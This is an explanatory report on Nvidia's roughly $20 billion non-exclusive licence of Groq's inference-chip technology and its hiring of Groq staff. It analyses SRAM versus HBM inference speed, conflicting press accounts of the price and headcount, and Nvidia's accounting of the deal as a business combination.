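# Nvidia's $20 billion licensing agreement with Groq and the end of OpenAI's talks with Groq

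## Groq, Nvidia, OpenAI and the demand for fast inference

On December 24, 2025, Groq, a Californian designer of chips for running AI models, announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology and was hiring its founder and other senior staff. CNBC reported that the price was $20 billion. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025), published the same day, noted that this would be Nvidia's largest deal. On February 2, 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* reported, citing one unnamed source, that the deal had ended OpenAI's talks with Groq about getting fast computing power.

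Groq was small compared with Nvidia and OpenAI. Its attraction was that its chips produce text for a single user faster than the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which Nvidia built its AI business, though they need a lot of hardware to do it. Both the speed and the expense result from where a chip stores a model's data.

### Why memory sets the pace

Training sets a model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that encode what it has learned. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. A language model generates an answer as a series of tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Every token depends on the ones before it, so, as Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, said, "you can't accurately generate the 100th token until you've generated the 99th" (Groq, 2023).

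Inference has two phases, which Ma and Patterson (2026) describe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, drawing on their work at Google. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, and memory limits how fast it can go.

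To produce a token, the processor multiplies a list of numbers by the weights of the model's first layer, passes the result to the second layer, and continues through the last. A GPU's fast on-chip cache is too small to hold all those weights. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has 40 megabytes of this cache and, in its smaller version, 40 gigabytes of memory on separate chips beside the processor. Even a small language model takes up about 13 gigabytes. By the time the processor reaches the last layer, later weights have replaced the first layer's in the cache, so it has to fetch all the weights again for the next token.

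Each fetched weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) estimate that decode performs one or two arithmetic operations per byte of data. Their figures for Nvidia's H100 (about 990 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second) imply that the chip needs nearly 300 operations per byte to stay busy. With one user, almost all of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it waits for data.

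### The speed limit for one user

Let S be the number of bytes that the processor must read for each token, and B the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second. Reading takes at least S/B seconds per token. Therefore

tokens per second ≤ B ÷ S.

More bandwidth or a smaller S raises this limit, but faster arithmetic does not. Engineers can shrink S by storing each weight in fewer bits or by designing a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for any one token. The calculation leaves out the key-value cache, the model's record of the conversation so far, which the processor must also reread at every step.

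For a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, S is 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, from the previous Blackwell generation, has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which gives a limit of 114 tokens per second. For the current generation, Rubin, Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 19.2 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to 274 tokens per second.

Groq's language processing unit (LPU) holds the weights in SRAM, fast and costly memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, instead of in external memory. According to Groq (2024), the first-generation chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM and up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Nvidia says the Groq 3 LPU, the successor it now sells, has 500 megabytes and 150 terabytes per second.

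A 70-gigabyte model does not fit on a first-generation LPU, which holds 230 megabytes. If the model is split in sequence across some 305 chips, each chip reads its part in about 2.9 millionths of a second, but a token has to pass through all the chips in turn, which takes at least 875 millionths of a second. That limits one user to 1,143 tokens per second, the same result as dividing one chip's 80 terabytes per second by 70 gigabytes. Only one chip at a time works on that user's token, so the bandwidth of all 305 chips cannot be added together to give one user a limit in the hundreds of thousands. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Efficient LLM Inference* that this kind of pipeline raises the total output for all users without making it faster for each one.

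| Chip | Memory per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Limit for one user, tokens per second | Chips needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB external | 8 TB/s | 114 | 1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB external | 19.2 TB/s | 274 | 1 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 230 MB SRAM | 80 TB/s | 1,143 | 305 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 500 MB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 2,143 | 140 |

*Limits for a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with the model laid out as a pipeline where it needs more than one chip.*

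The table understates how fast GPUs can serve a single user, because several chips can share each layer and read different parts of it at the same time. They must then stop to combine their partial results several times per layer, which reduces the gain. Davies and colleagues, who work for Nvidia's research arm, modelled idealised chips with 4 terabytes per second of external memory bandwidth each. On a 70-billion-parameter model, eight chips reached 486 tokens per second and 128 chips reached about 2,100. LPUs can share layers too, in which case the pipeline limit no longer holds and the delays between chips matter more.

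Real machines are slower than these limits, and the gap is large for SRAM machines. Groq announced more than 300 tokens per second per user on Meta's Llama 2 70B in November 2023. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 284 on Llama 3 70B in April 2024, in results that Groq published. Both figures are about a quarter of the limit in the table.

An independent laboratory comparison shows a wider gap. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B at two bytes per parameter on a Groq system of 72 cards and on a single A100. With one user, the Groq system produced 328 to 336 tokens per second and the GPU 73 to 84. The 72 LPUs together were about four times as fast as the GPU, although each LPU has fifty times the A100's bandwidth. The GPU reached well over half of its theoretical limit of about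 120 tokens per second, while the Groq system reached about 6 percent of its pipeline limit. Part of the loss probably occurred outside the chips, since after every token an ordinary processor had to choose the next one and broadcast it to nine servers. GPUs have similar overheads. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that an H100 serving one user with a small model achieved only 27 percent of its peak bandwidth, because the central processor took time to launch each operation.

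What survives all this is a real advantage for SRAM in single-user speed, of a few times rather than fifty.

### What the speed costs

Hundreds of chips can work as one machine only if they stay synchronized. In a GPU, caches and schedulers control what is fetched and when during the run, so the time each step takes varies. Groq's chips omit those parts. Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* describes an assembly line in which a compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes every calculation and data movement in advance, both within and between chips. Each first-generation chip has 16 direct links to other chips, without switches.

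The 305 chips in the table would hold only the weights, with no room for the key-value cache or intermediate results. According to Patel and Singh, serving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in practice takes about 576 LPUs, in roughly nine racks. At the average of 185 watts per chip on Groq's data sheet, the LPUs alone would draw about 107 kilowatts, compared with about one kilowatt for a single B200. Cerebras, another American startup, follows the same principle with a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, and according to *RPU* (2026) it needs four wafers for a 70-billion-parameter model.

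A machine of that size has to bring in enough revenue to justify its cost, and GPUs have the advantage when serving many people at once. When a chip handles a batch of users together, it reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token, which spreads the work of reading across the batch.

Patel and Singh put the key-value cache of Llama 3 70B at 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. A hundred such conversations add 130 gigabytes to the 70 gigabytes of weights, and the total of 200 gigabytes fits in the memory of one Rubin GPU. At 19.2 terabytes per second, the GPU can read all of it about 96 times per second, and each pass produces one token for every user. Each user gets a little over a third of the speed that a lone user would have, but the GPU's total output rises from 274 tokens per second to about 9,600. On first-generation LPUs, the caches for those hundred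 conversations would fill the SRAM of another 565 chips.

Usami and colleagues measured that the single A100 overtook the 72 Groq cards once it was serving more than four users. With 32 users and short texts, the A100 produced up to 2,144 tokens per second. The Groq system could not batch requests because its compiled program accepted only one at a time, and a second full-length conversation would not have fitted in its memory. It also took about four seconds to process a prompt of 1,600 tokens, compared with a tenth of a second on the A100.

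Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, compared the economics of Groq's first-generation chips and Nvidia's H100 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia's systems delivered about ten times as much per dollar of components when the goal was the highest total output. Groq had the advantage when customers wanted speed for each user, partly because its wafers were cheap and it had no HBM to buy. Few customers at the time wanted to pay extra for speed. Patel and Nishball wrote that services tuned for it did not exist because the economics were so bad, but they expected AI agents to change this.

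Engineers at Nvidia and Google doubt that SRAM alone is enough. Davies and colleagues found that designs without external memory become nearly ten times less cost-effective than the alternatives when users do not need high speed. Ma and Patterson call such designs insufficient because language models outgrew them, and note that both Groq and Cerebras later had to add external memory. Nvidia and Google both sell or rent out chips that depend on HBM, so neither is neutral. But Nvidia's use of Groq's technology fits the engineers' assessment. According to Nvidia, its Groq 3 LPX rack has 12 terabytes of external memory in addition to 128 gigabytes of SRAM, and works alongside GPUs.

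### The three companies

Jonathan Ross founded Groq in 2016 after working at Google on its in-house AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *AI chip startup Groq raises $750 million at a $6.9 billion valuation* (Çıtak, 2025) calls him the TPU's architect. Groq first named its chip the Tensor Streaming Processor, then rebranded it as the LPU to stress its strength in generative AI, according to Notebookcheck. The company sold racks of LPUs and rented out access to openly available models through a cloud service, GroqCloud. On September 17, 2025, it announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $6.9 billion (Groq, 2025). *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (IEEE ComSoc) puts its previous valuation at $2.8 billion and notes a second advantage of the chip's design, which is that it avoids the HBM shortage by not using HBM. Groq was still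 using an old 14-nanometre manufacturing process but planned to move to 4 nanometres.

Nvidia already dominated the market for AI accelerators when it made the deal. Patel and Singh cite estimates that GPUs account for about 80 percent of AI accelerator revenue, and that Nvidia alone will hold 70 to 75 percent of the market through the decade. They attribute much of this to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. AMD's MI300X, for instance, has better specifications than Nvidia's H100 but ran slower in an independent test because its software was less mature. Nvidia's lead is largest in training. In inference, it competes with AMD, the cloud companies' own chips, and startups such as Cerebras and, until December 2025, Groq.

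OpenAI is one of Nvidia's largest customers and told Reuters that Nvidia powers the vast majority of its inference. GPUs are fast enough for most ChatGPT users. Coding requires more speed because a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it shows any result, and an agent repeats this at every step of a task. Generating 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second, but only ten seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on January 30, 2026 that customers using its coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work". Reuters' sources said OpenAI was dissatisfied with the speed of Nvidia's hardware on such tasks, and one of them said it would need faster chips for about 10 percent of its future inference computing. That is still a large amount of computing, and SRAM chips are strongest in this part of the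 market.

### Three ways to obtain a startup's technology

A large company that wants what a startup has made can buy the startup's shares. It then takes over the whole company, including its patents, contracts, employees and debts, and pays the shareholders directly. It can instead buy only certain assets, such as patents, designs or equipment. The startup then continues to exist as a legal entity and receives the money, which it may pass on to its investors, and the buyer has to offer jobs to any staff it wants. In the United States, purchases of either kind above a certain size generally require a premerger notification to the antitrust authorities.

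The remaining way is to license the technology and hire the people who understand it, often called a reverse acqui-hire. The startup keeps its patents and continues to exist as a company. If the licence is non-exclusive, the startup can still use the technology and license it to others, although it may have few people left who can develop it. A non-exclusive licence does not usually require a premerger notification.

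Microsoft made an early deal of this kind in 2024 with Inflection, an AI startup. According to a Reuters report cited by IEEE ComSoc, Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million to use Inflection's models and hire most of its staff, and Inflection used the fee to pay its investors 1.5 times what they had put in. In June 2025, Meta combined a share purchase with hiring when it bought 49 percent of the data company Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The agreement that Groq announced resembles Microsoft's in form. The accounts, the lawsuit and the official inquiries all bear on how far it differs from a purchase in substance.

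### Timeline

- September 17, 2025: Groq announces $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $6.9 billion.
- September 2025: Nvidia announces that it intends to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI.
- Early October 2025: OpenAI agrees to buy six gigawatts' worth of AMD chips over five years, as heise online's *Tension between Nvidia and OpenAI* records.
- December 24, 2025: Groq announces the licence to Nvidia and the departure of its founder, its president and other staff.
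- January 2026: OpenAI and Cerebras announce a contract for 750 megawatts of fast inference capacity through 2028.
- February 2, 2026: Reuters reports that the Nvidia deal shut down OpenAI's talks with Groq.
- By September 2026: Nvidia has introduced Groq 3 LPX, its rack of inference chips based on Groq's technology.
- September 9, 2026: The New York Times reports a Justice Department investigation into whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

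## What Nvidia and Groq announced

Groq said in a five-sentence announcement that it had signed a "non-exclusive licensing agreement with Nvidia for Groq's inference technology". Jonathan Ross, Groq president Sunny Madra and "other members of the Groq team" would join Nvidia to help develop the licensed technology and expand its use. Groq would continue as an independent company with Simon Edwards as chief executive, and GroqCloud would keep running without interruption. Edwards had been Groq's chief financial officer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

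Groq did not disclose the price, how many people were leaving, which patents or chip designs Nvidia could use, how long the licence would last, or whether Nvidia had bought anything outright. The contract presumably covers most of this, but neither company has made it public.

Nvidia said nothing publicly, according to the newsletter The Chip Letter, but the Financial Times obtained an email that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sent to staff. Wccftech's *No, NVIDIA Isn’t Acquiring Groq, But Jensen Just Executed a ‘Surgical’ Masterclass* quotes the main passage. Huang wrote that Nvidia planned to build Groq's processors into its "AI factory" architecture, Nvidia's term for data centres designed to run AI. He said Nvidia was hiring Groq's people and licensing its intellectual property, but "we are not acquiring Groq as a company". That wording rules out a purchase of Groq's shares but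 is compatible with buying nearly all of its assets.

### What CNBC reported

Shortly before Groq's statement, CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying Groq's assets for $20 billion in cash. Outlook Business' *What Nvidia-Groq $20Bn Deal Means* adds that the purchase excluded the cloud business. CNBC's main source, as Constellation Research noted, was Alex Davis, chief executive of the investment firm Disruptive. The firm had led Groq's September funding round and had invested more than $500 million in Groq since its founding, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia agrees to buy Groq assets for $20B*.

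Some outlets relayed this as a purchase of Groq itself. An AFP story on SpaceDaily said CNBC had reported an outright purchase, then cited a person close to the matter who said no sale had taken place. But in a letter to Huang, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) cite a CNBC headline about Nvidia buying "Groq's assets". Either CNBC refined its story or other outlets simplified it. Either way, part of the contradiction disappears, because Groq could have sold its whole chip business and remained an independent company under Edwards, with its cloud service running as before.

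Groq named no price, so the price is not a point of conflict either. Four days later, Axios cited sources close to the deal who confirmed a value of about $20 billion and said no equity was changing hands, which fits Huang's email. The same sources said staff would receive part of their money as Nvidia stock, so "in cash" was probably too simple. In September 2026 Reuters called it a $17 billion deal. Kwon (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"*, reports that shareholders suing over the deal give that figure for the licence fee without the stock.

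The accounts conflict over who owns the technology. If Nvidia had bought all of Groq's assets except the cloud business, it would own the patents and chip designs and need no licence, and Groq could not license them to anyone else. Groq and Huang, who speak for the two parties to the contract, both described a licence. Davis was well placed to know what his firm would be paid, but he had less reason to be careful about the legal form.

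Both accounts could still be partly right if Nvidia licensed the patents and bought other things, such as equipment. Chris Sklarin of Alumni Ventures, another investor in Groq, describes roughly this arrangement in *Why NVIDIA's Groq Deal Could Signal a Regulatory Reckoning for Tech M&A*, where he writes that Nvidia paid for Groq's technology and "core chip assets" while "licensing (not purchasing)" the intellectual property. But he later writes that Nvidia "acquired" Groq's core chip technology. Investors get their money whether Nvidia licensed the technology or bought it, and Davis may have been speaking just as loosely.

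### What "non-exclusive" leaves open

If the companies' description is accurate, Groq still owns its technology and can license it again. AMD, for example, could ask Groq for the same license, and Nvidia could not block it by claiming exclusive rights.

The "non-exclusive" label does not require Groq to grant anyone else a licence, or to offer one at a price that makes sense. A non-exclusive contract can also carry conditions, for instance that Groq may license its patents to others but not hand over complete chip designs. In March 2026, Warren and Blumenthal asked Huang who would own the intellectual property in the LPU and whether other companies would still be able to license its designs, which suggests that the announcement had not made this clear.

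Groq can license its patents to another company as easily as before and hand over copies of its design files and compiler source code, but it cannot copy what its engineers know, such as why they laid out a circuit a certain way, which alternatives failed, and what breaks when someone changes a part. This knowledge matters a great deal for Groq's chips because the compiler plans every calculation and data transfer in advance, across hundreds of chips. A licensee that wanted more memory on each chip, or a newer manufacturing process than Groq's 14 nanometres, would probably have to rework the compiler too. Most of the people who know how to do that now seem to work for Nvidia.

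In *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a comment for the University of Chicago Law Review, Fridman (2026) argues that an AI startup's most valuable assets are its know-how and business information, and that a reverse acqui-hire transfers both, whatever the licence says. Applying similar reasoning to Groq, Warren and Blumenthal expect it to innovate more slowly without its key employees, which makes a licence less valuable to other companies. They also write that Nvidia appears to want to "keep the fiction of competition alive", a phrase from an analyst quoted by CNBC.

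A new licensee might also miss out on later improvements. Whatever the former Groq engineers design at Nvidia would normally belong to Nvidia. Unless the contract gives Groq rights to that work, a new licensee would get the technology roughly as it stood in December 2025, plus anything Groq's remaining staff have added. Downing (2026) reported in October, in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, that Groq itself now plans to deploy Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks. Groq is therefore turning to Nvidia, its licensee, for the newer version of the technology.

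Still, the legal permission has some value even without the people. Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, but according to Fridman, $620 million of its payment was for a licence and $30 million was for an agreement not to sue. A company that hires a startup's engineers and then builds the startup's product without permission risks a lawsuit over patents and trade secrets. A chipmaker with its own experienced team might pay Groq for the same protection, or to save some years of design work.

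The price is odd because Nvidia agreed to pay nearly three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued all of Groq in September, for a right that Groq could also sell to Nvidia's competitors. The technology may be worth more to Nvidia, which has far more customers to sell it to, or the payment may have covered more than the licence. *Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026), written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, takes the second view. It quotes legal scholars who call the licence fee "really a means to pay off" the startup's venture investors, although they were describing reverse acqui-hires in general, not Groq.

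The payments Axios described fit Shannon's reading. Most Groq shareholders were to receive a per-share payment based on the $20 billion valuation, with about 85 percent paid immediately, another 10 percent in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year. They could have expected much the same if Nvidia had bought the company. But a licensor may also pass a large fee on to its owners, so the payments alone do not show that the licence was a pretext.

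### How many people moved

Groq named only Ross and Madra among the people joining Nvidia. W.Media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) gives Ross's title that January as chief software architect. Sklarin adds that Groq's senior engineering leaders also joined Nvidia, but does not name them.

The terms Axios reported gave other employees good reason to follow. Those who moved to Nvidia would receive cash for the shares they had earned. Nvidia would replace their unearned shares with its own stock, based on Groq's $20 billion valuation, and deliver it on a schedule. About 50 people would receive their whole package early and in cash. Employees who stayed at Groq would also receive cash for the shares they had earned, along with a financial interest in the continuing company.

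Estimates of the total vary, partly because they count different groups. Two articles published on the same day give a range of 150 to 200 people. Kwon wrote one for a South Korean news site, and the other is *Perlik a Groq-ot a trükkös Nvidia-agyelszívás miatt* (2026), from the Hungarian trade publication HWSW.

| Estimate | Whom it counts | Published by | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 percent | All employees | Axios, December 28, 2025 | Unnamed sources close to the deal |
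| Roughly 80 percent | Engineers | Shannon, February 9, 2026 | None ("reportedly") |
| 150 to 200 people | Engineers | Kwon and HWSW, October 6, 2026 | None |

The lawsuit includes no number to check these against. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that the complaint alleges Groq's directors handed its "engineering workforce" to Nvidia. That sounds like all or nearly all of the engineers, but the plaintiffs have an interest in making the transfer look complete.

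The three estimates are difficult to reconcile. If the 150 to 200 engineers who left made up 80 percent of the engineering team, then about 38 to 50 engineers stayed at Groq. If only 10 percent of all employees stayed, Groq must have had at least 375 to 500 employees before the deal. That minimum assumes everyone outside engineering left, including the people who ran sales and finance.

The only headcount available for comparison is Fortune's (2024) report that Groq had 200 employees in August 2024, sixteen months before the deal. Ninety percent of 200 is 180, which is within the range of 150 to 200, but that range is supposed to cover only engineers. Groq had also raised a great deal of money since then and may well have grown. Unless it had nearly doubled in size, at least one of the estimates is wrong, though they are all round numbers and small errors would explain some of the mismatch.

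Axios's figure is the most credible, because only Axios indicates where its figure came from. But its article appeared only four days after the announcement and said that the employees "are said to be joining" Nvidia. It was reporting what people close to the deal expected, and some employees may have decided otherwise. The two October articles share a date and a range, so they seem to repeat a single estimate. It is reasonable to conclude that a large majority of Groq's engineers left, and probably a large majority of its staff, but not to rely on any of the exact percentages.

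## What Nvidia's accounts show about the price and the purchase

Nvidia had to disclose some of the deal's terms in its annual report for the year ended January 25, 2026. They appear in one short paragraph of the financial statements, headed "Note 2 - Groq". This paragraph is stronger evidence than the press reports from December because outside auditors examined the statements and Nvidia is legally liable for falsehoods in them.

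| Entry in Note 2 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Paid at closing | 13.0 |
| Payable within one year, including imputed interest | 4 |
| Goodwill | 14.4 |
| Developed technology, with a useful life of five years | 2.5 |

Nvidia's payments add up to $17.0 billion, while the goodwill and technology it recorded in return add up to $16.9 billion. The difference is interest on the $4 billion that Nvidia could pay later. Accountants treat part of a deferred payment as interest even if the contract doesn't include any. Nvidia carried the debt at $3.92 billion on January 25, which brings the total to $16.9 billion when added to the $13.0 billion paid at closing.

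This match bears on the dispute over whether Nvidia licensed Groq's technology or bought its assets. In Note 2, Nvidia describes a non-exclusive licence for LPU technology and the hiring of "certain Groq employees", and adds that "no customer contracts, existing products, or equity interests were purchased". That list does not mention patents, design files or equipment. But goodwill and one technology asset account for the whole price, allowing for rounding, so any equipment Nvidia bought was probably worth no more than $100 million or $200 million. A purchase of the patents would contradict the description of a licence. The filing therefore supports Groq and Huang over CNBC's report of an asset purchase.

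Nvidia treated the Groq agreement as the purchase of a business in its accounts, although its results announcement of February 25, 2026 listed it among partnerships and product news. The accounts have one category for "patents and licensed technology" and another for intangible assets that came with acquisitions. The licence category grew by only $79 million over the year, so it cannot contain Groq's $2.5 billion. The acquisition category grew by about $2.8 billion.

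### How a licence can count as buying a business

Goodwill is the part of a purchase price left over after the buyer has valued every asset it can identify. A company can record new goodwill only if it has bought a business. If it has bought only assets, it spreads the whole price across them. The $14.4 billion of goodwill therefore means that Nvidia accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business, although Note 2 does not use the term "business combination."

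Under American accounting rules, a business must have inputs, such as technology, and a process that can turn them into products. An organised team of skilled employees can serve as the process. The business does not need to be a separate company or to have any sales yet. Groq's licence gave Nvidia the technology, and the engineers Nvidia hired knew how to turn it into chips.

Before applying this definition, a company checks whether substantially all of the fair value acquired lies in a single identifiable asset or a group of similar ones. Nvidia summarises this screen test in Note 1. If the value is that concentrated, the company has bought an asset and does not need to apply the definition. Accountants usually take "substantially all" to mean about 90 percent. Nvidia has not published its calculation, but the only asset it identified was the technology, which made up $2.5 billion of the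 $16.9 billion, or 15 percent. If Nvidia had taken the licence without hiring anyone, the licence would have been almost all of what it acquired, and the deal would probably have counted as an asset purchase.

The classification also affects Nvidia's profits. Nvidia will write off the technology over five years, at $500 million a year, while goodwill stays on the books at full value unless the company decides it has lost value. If Nvidia had treated the deal as an asset purchase and written off the entire $16.9 billion over five years, the annual cost would have been about $3.4 billion. Nvidia therefore had some reason to prefer the treatment it chose, but not a strong one. The $2.9 billion difference is less than 3 percent of the $120 billion it earned that year, and a company has little choice under the accounting rules once it has taken on both a technology and the team behind it.

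### What the goodwill was for

Goodwill makes up $14.4 billion of the $16.9 billion recorded value, or about 85 percent. That is nearly three times the $5.2 billion Nvidia carried from all its earlier acquisitions at the start of the year. Nvidia attributes the goodwill primarily to "the workforce and future development of the licensed technology".

The 85 percent of the price recorded as goodwill may cover more than the workforce. In a business combination, the rules do not allow a buyer to list a workforce as a separate asset, so its value goes into goodwill with everything else that has no separate entry. Goodwill can also include the extra sales that Nvidia expects from combining Groq's technology with its GPUs, the benefit of keeping the engineers away from a competitor, and any overpayment. Nvidia gives no breakdown. The "future development" it mentions refers to chips that did not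 yet exist in December 2025.

The split also depends heavily on how Nvidia valued the technology. It used the cost to recreate, an estimate of the cost of developing an equivalent from scratch. Another common method estimates the profits that a technology will bring in. For a chip that Nvidia could sell to its existing customers, that method might well have produced a much larger figure than $2.5 billion, and goodwill would have been smaller by the difference.

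Nvidia estimated that it could recreate the technology for about $2.5 billion, but it paid nearly seven times as much. Recreating it would have taken time and required engineers who knew how. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so Nvidia could have tried to hire Groq's engineers one by one without paying Groq anything. The licence spared Nvidia a lawsuit over what they had built at Groq, and Groq's cooperation let the team move together. The licence and the engineers were worth much more to Nvidia together than separately, and any accounting method that divides the extra value between them is partly arbitrary.

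Nvidia's own explanation still suggests that this was not an ordinary licence. A company that licenses a technology normally expects most of the value to lie in the technology as it stands. Nvidia attributed most of the value to the people who had made it and to what would come next, in a document where it had to be careful. The explanation is also consistent with estimates that a large majority of Groq's engineers left, although Nvidia does not say how many it hired.

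In the same note, Nvidia left out the usual estimate of what its results would have been with the acquired business included, because the effect was "not material". Nvidia did not acquire Groq's customers or products, so the deal brought it hardly any revenue at first. Nvidia also says that the goodwill is tax deductible, which is typical when a buyer acquires assets but unusual when it buys a company's shares. American tax law generally spreads the deduction over fifteen years, so at the federal rate of 21 percent it would save Nvidia about $200 million a year, or $3 billion in total. Groq owes tax on the fee, which is one of the complaints in the shareholder lawsuit.

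### Why the accounting does not settle the legal question

Under the accounting rules, the treatment of a deal depends on what the buyer obtained. Nvidia could have obtained a working chip business without Groq having sold one, because a non-exclusive licence lets both companies use the same technology. Nvidia's accounts are therefore not an admission that it bought Groq.

The legal tests differ from the accounting ones. US merger law applies to acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, and employees are not assets that a company can sell. The authorities and the courts decide whether a licence combined with mass hiring falls under that law, and they do not have to follow the accounting treatment. In Delaware, where the shareholders sued, a company generally needs its shareholders' approval to sell all or substantially all of its assets. That test depends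 on what Groq gave up, and Nvidia's accounts contain very little about that.

Lawyers who argue that the licence was a formality can still cite Note 2 as evidence, because Nvidia states there that most of the value lay outside the licence. Nvidia's lawyers can cite the same paragraph to show that the company bought no shares, customers or products.

### From $17 billion to $20 billion

Nvidia recorded a price of $17 billion in its accounts, while the press had reported $20 billion. The difference may be the $3 billion in Nvidia stock for the Groq employees who moved. According to 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reports by CNBC and the Financial Times, court documents from the shareholder lawsuit of October 2026 list that stock separately from $17 billion for all shareholders. Kwon gives the same two amounts but describes the $17 billion as a licence fee paid to Groq.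 This is closer to Nvidia's filing, since Nvidia bought no shares and so had no reason to pay the shareholders directly.

The stock consisted of restricted stock units (RSUs), which are shares promised to an employee and delivered over time, usually on condition that the employee stays. Accountants treat shares that employees still have to earn as pay for future work, not as part of the purchase price, so Note 2 could correctly leave the RSUs out. Nvidia's RSUs generally take four years to earn, so $3 billion of them would add about $750 million a year to its staff costs.

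The explanation is convincing, but the $3 billion is less certain than the $17 billion. Nvidia does not report the Groq employees' stock separately. It granted $9.4 billion of stock awards to its staff in the year to January 2026 and about $8 billion more in the following quarter. Either total could include a $3 billion award, but neither confirms it. The two plaintiffs had left Groq before the deal, according to 金融界. By the time they sued, Nvidia's $17 billion had been public for months, and anyone could have subtracted it from $20 billion to get $3 billion. Axios's sources had already described such stock awards in December, which provides some independent support, but they did not give the awards' value.

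If the $3 billion figure is right, the awards average between $15 million and $20 million for each of the 150 to 200 engineers who reportedly moved. The average would be lower if many people outside engineering also moved, and the founder and senior managers probably received much more than the rest.

### When Nvidia paid, and who received the money

Nvidia's unaudited quarterly reports for 2026 show when it paid most of the rest. On April 26, it owed $3,957 million under the Groq agreement, $36 million more than in January (Nvidia, *Form 10-Q*, 2026). The increase is three months of imputed interest, at about 3.7 percent a year. Nvidia's report for the following quarter (2026) lists a payment of $2,944 million on a line labelled "Groq, Inc." and a remaining debt of $986 million on July 26.

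The debt fell by $2,971 million over those three months, more than the recorded payment, even though interest was still accruing. Nvidia most likely paid $3.0 billion and recorded about $56 million of it elsewhere as interest. The remaining $986 million would grow with interest to almost exactly $1.0 billion by late December 2026, when the year allowed for payment ends.

| Part of the $20 billion | Amount | When | Basis |
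|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | $13.0 billion | December 2025 | Nvidia's annual report |
| Deferred cash | about $3.0 billion | Between April 27 and July 26, 2026 | Calculated from Nvidia's quarterly reports |
| Deferred cash | about $1.0 billion | Due by late December 2026 | Calculated from Nvidia's quarterly reports |
| Nvidia RSUs | about $3 billion | As employees earn them | Lawsuit, as reported by Kwon and 金融界 |

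About 85 percent of the total was cash, so CNBC's description of the deal as $20 billion in cash was wrong, unless "in cash" referred only to the licence fee. The description also left out that Nvidia paid only 65 percent of the total at closing.

Nvidia's payments have so far followed the timetable that Axios reported for Groq's shareholders, but in different proportions. The payments are roughly 76, 18 and 6 percent of the $17 billion, compared with about 85, 10 and 5 percent in Axios's account.

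Both sets of figures could be correct, since Axios described what Groq's shareholders would receive and the accounts record what Nvidia paid Groq. Groq did not have to pass the money on in the same proportions. For example, if Groq distributed all of the first $13.0 billion and that was 85 percent of its planned payout, shareholders would receive $15.3 billion in total, leaving Groq $1.7 billion of the fee for taxes and its continuing business. These amounts are only illustrative, because Groq also had its own money and has not published its accounts.

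The filing also suggests that Groq paid the employees. Since Nvidia bought no equity, the cash that Axios said they would receive for shares they had already earned presumably came out of the licence fee. Nvidia's accounts neither confirm nor contradict the report that about 50 people would be paid in full, early and in cash.

### The price compared with Groq's valuation

Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025. Nvidia's cash payment was 2.5 times that valuation, or 2.9 times with the RSUs included. The higher ratio is probably the better comparison, because a startup's valuation normally includes shares that employees have yet to earn, and the RSUs replaced such shares. Both ratios understate how much Groq's owners gained, since the owners also kept the remaining company.

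The September valuation came from a funding round in which investors bought only a minority stake, and buyers who want control usually have to pay more. On the stock market, that premium is often between 20 and 50 percent, well short of the 150 percent or more that Nvidia paid over the September valuation. Part of the gap may come from a rise in Groq's value during the autumn, as one of Reuters' sources spoke of investor interest at $14 billion. Measured against that figure, the premium falls to between 21 and 43 percent, which would be unremarkable for a takeover but still remarkable for a non-exclusive licence.

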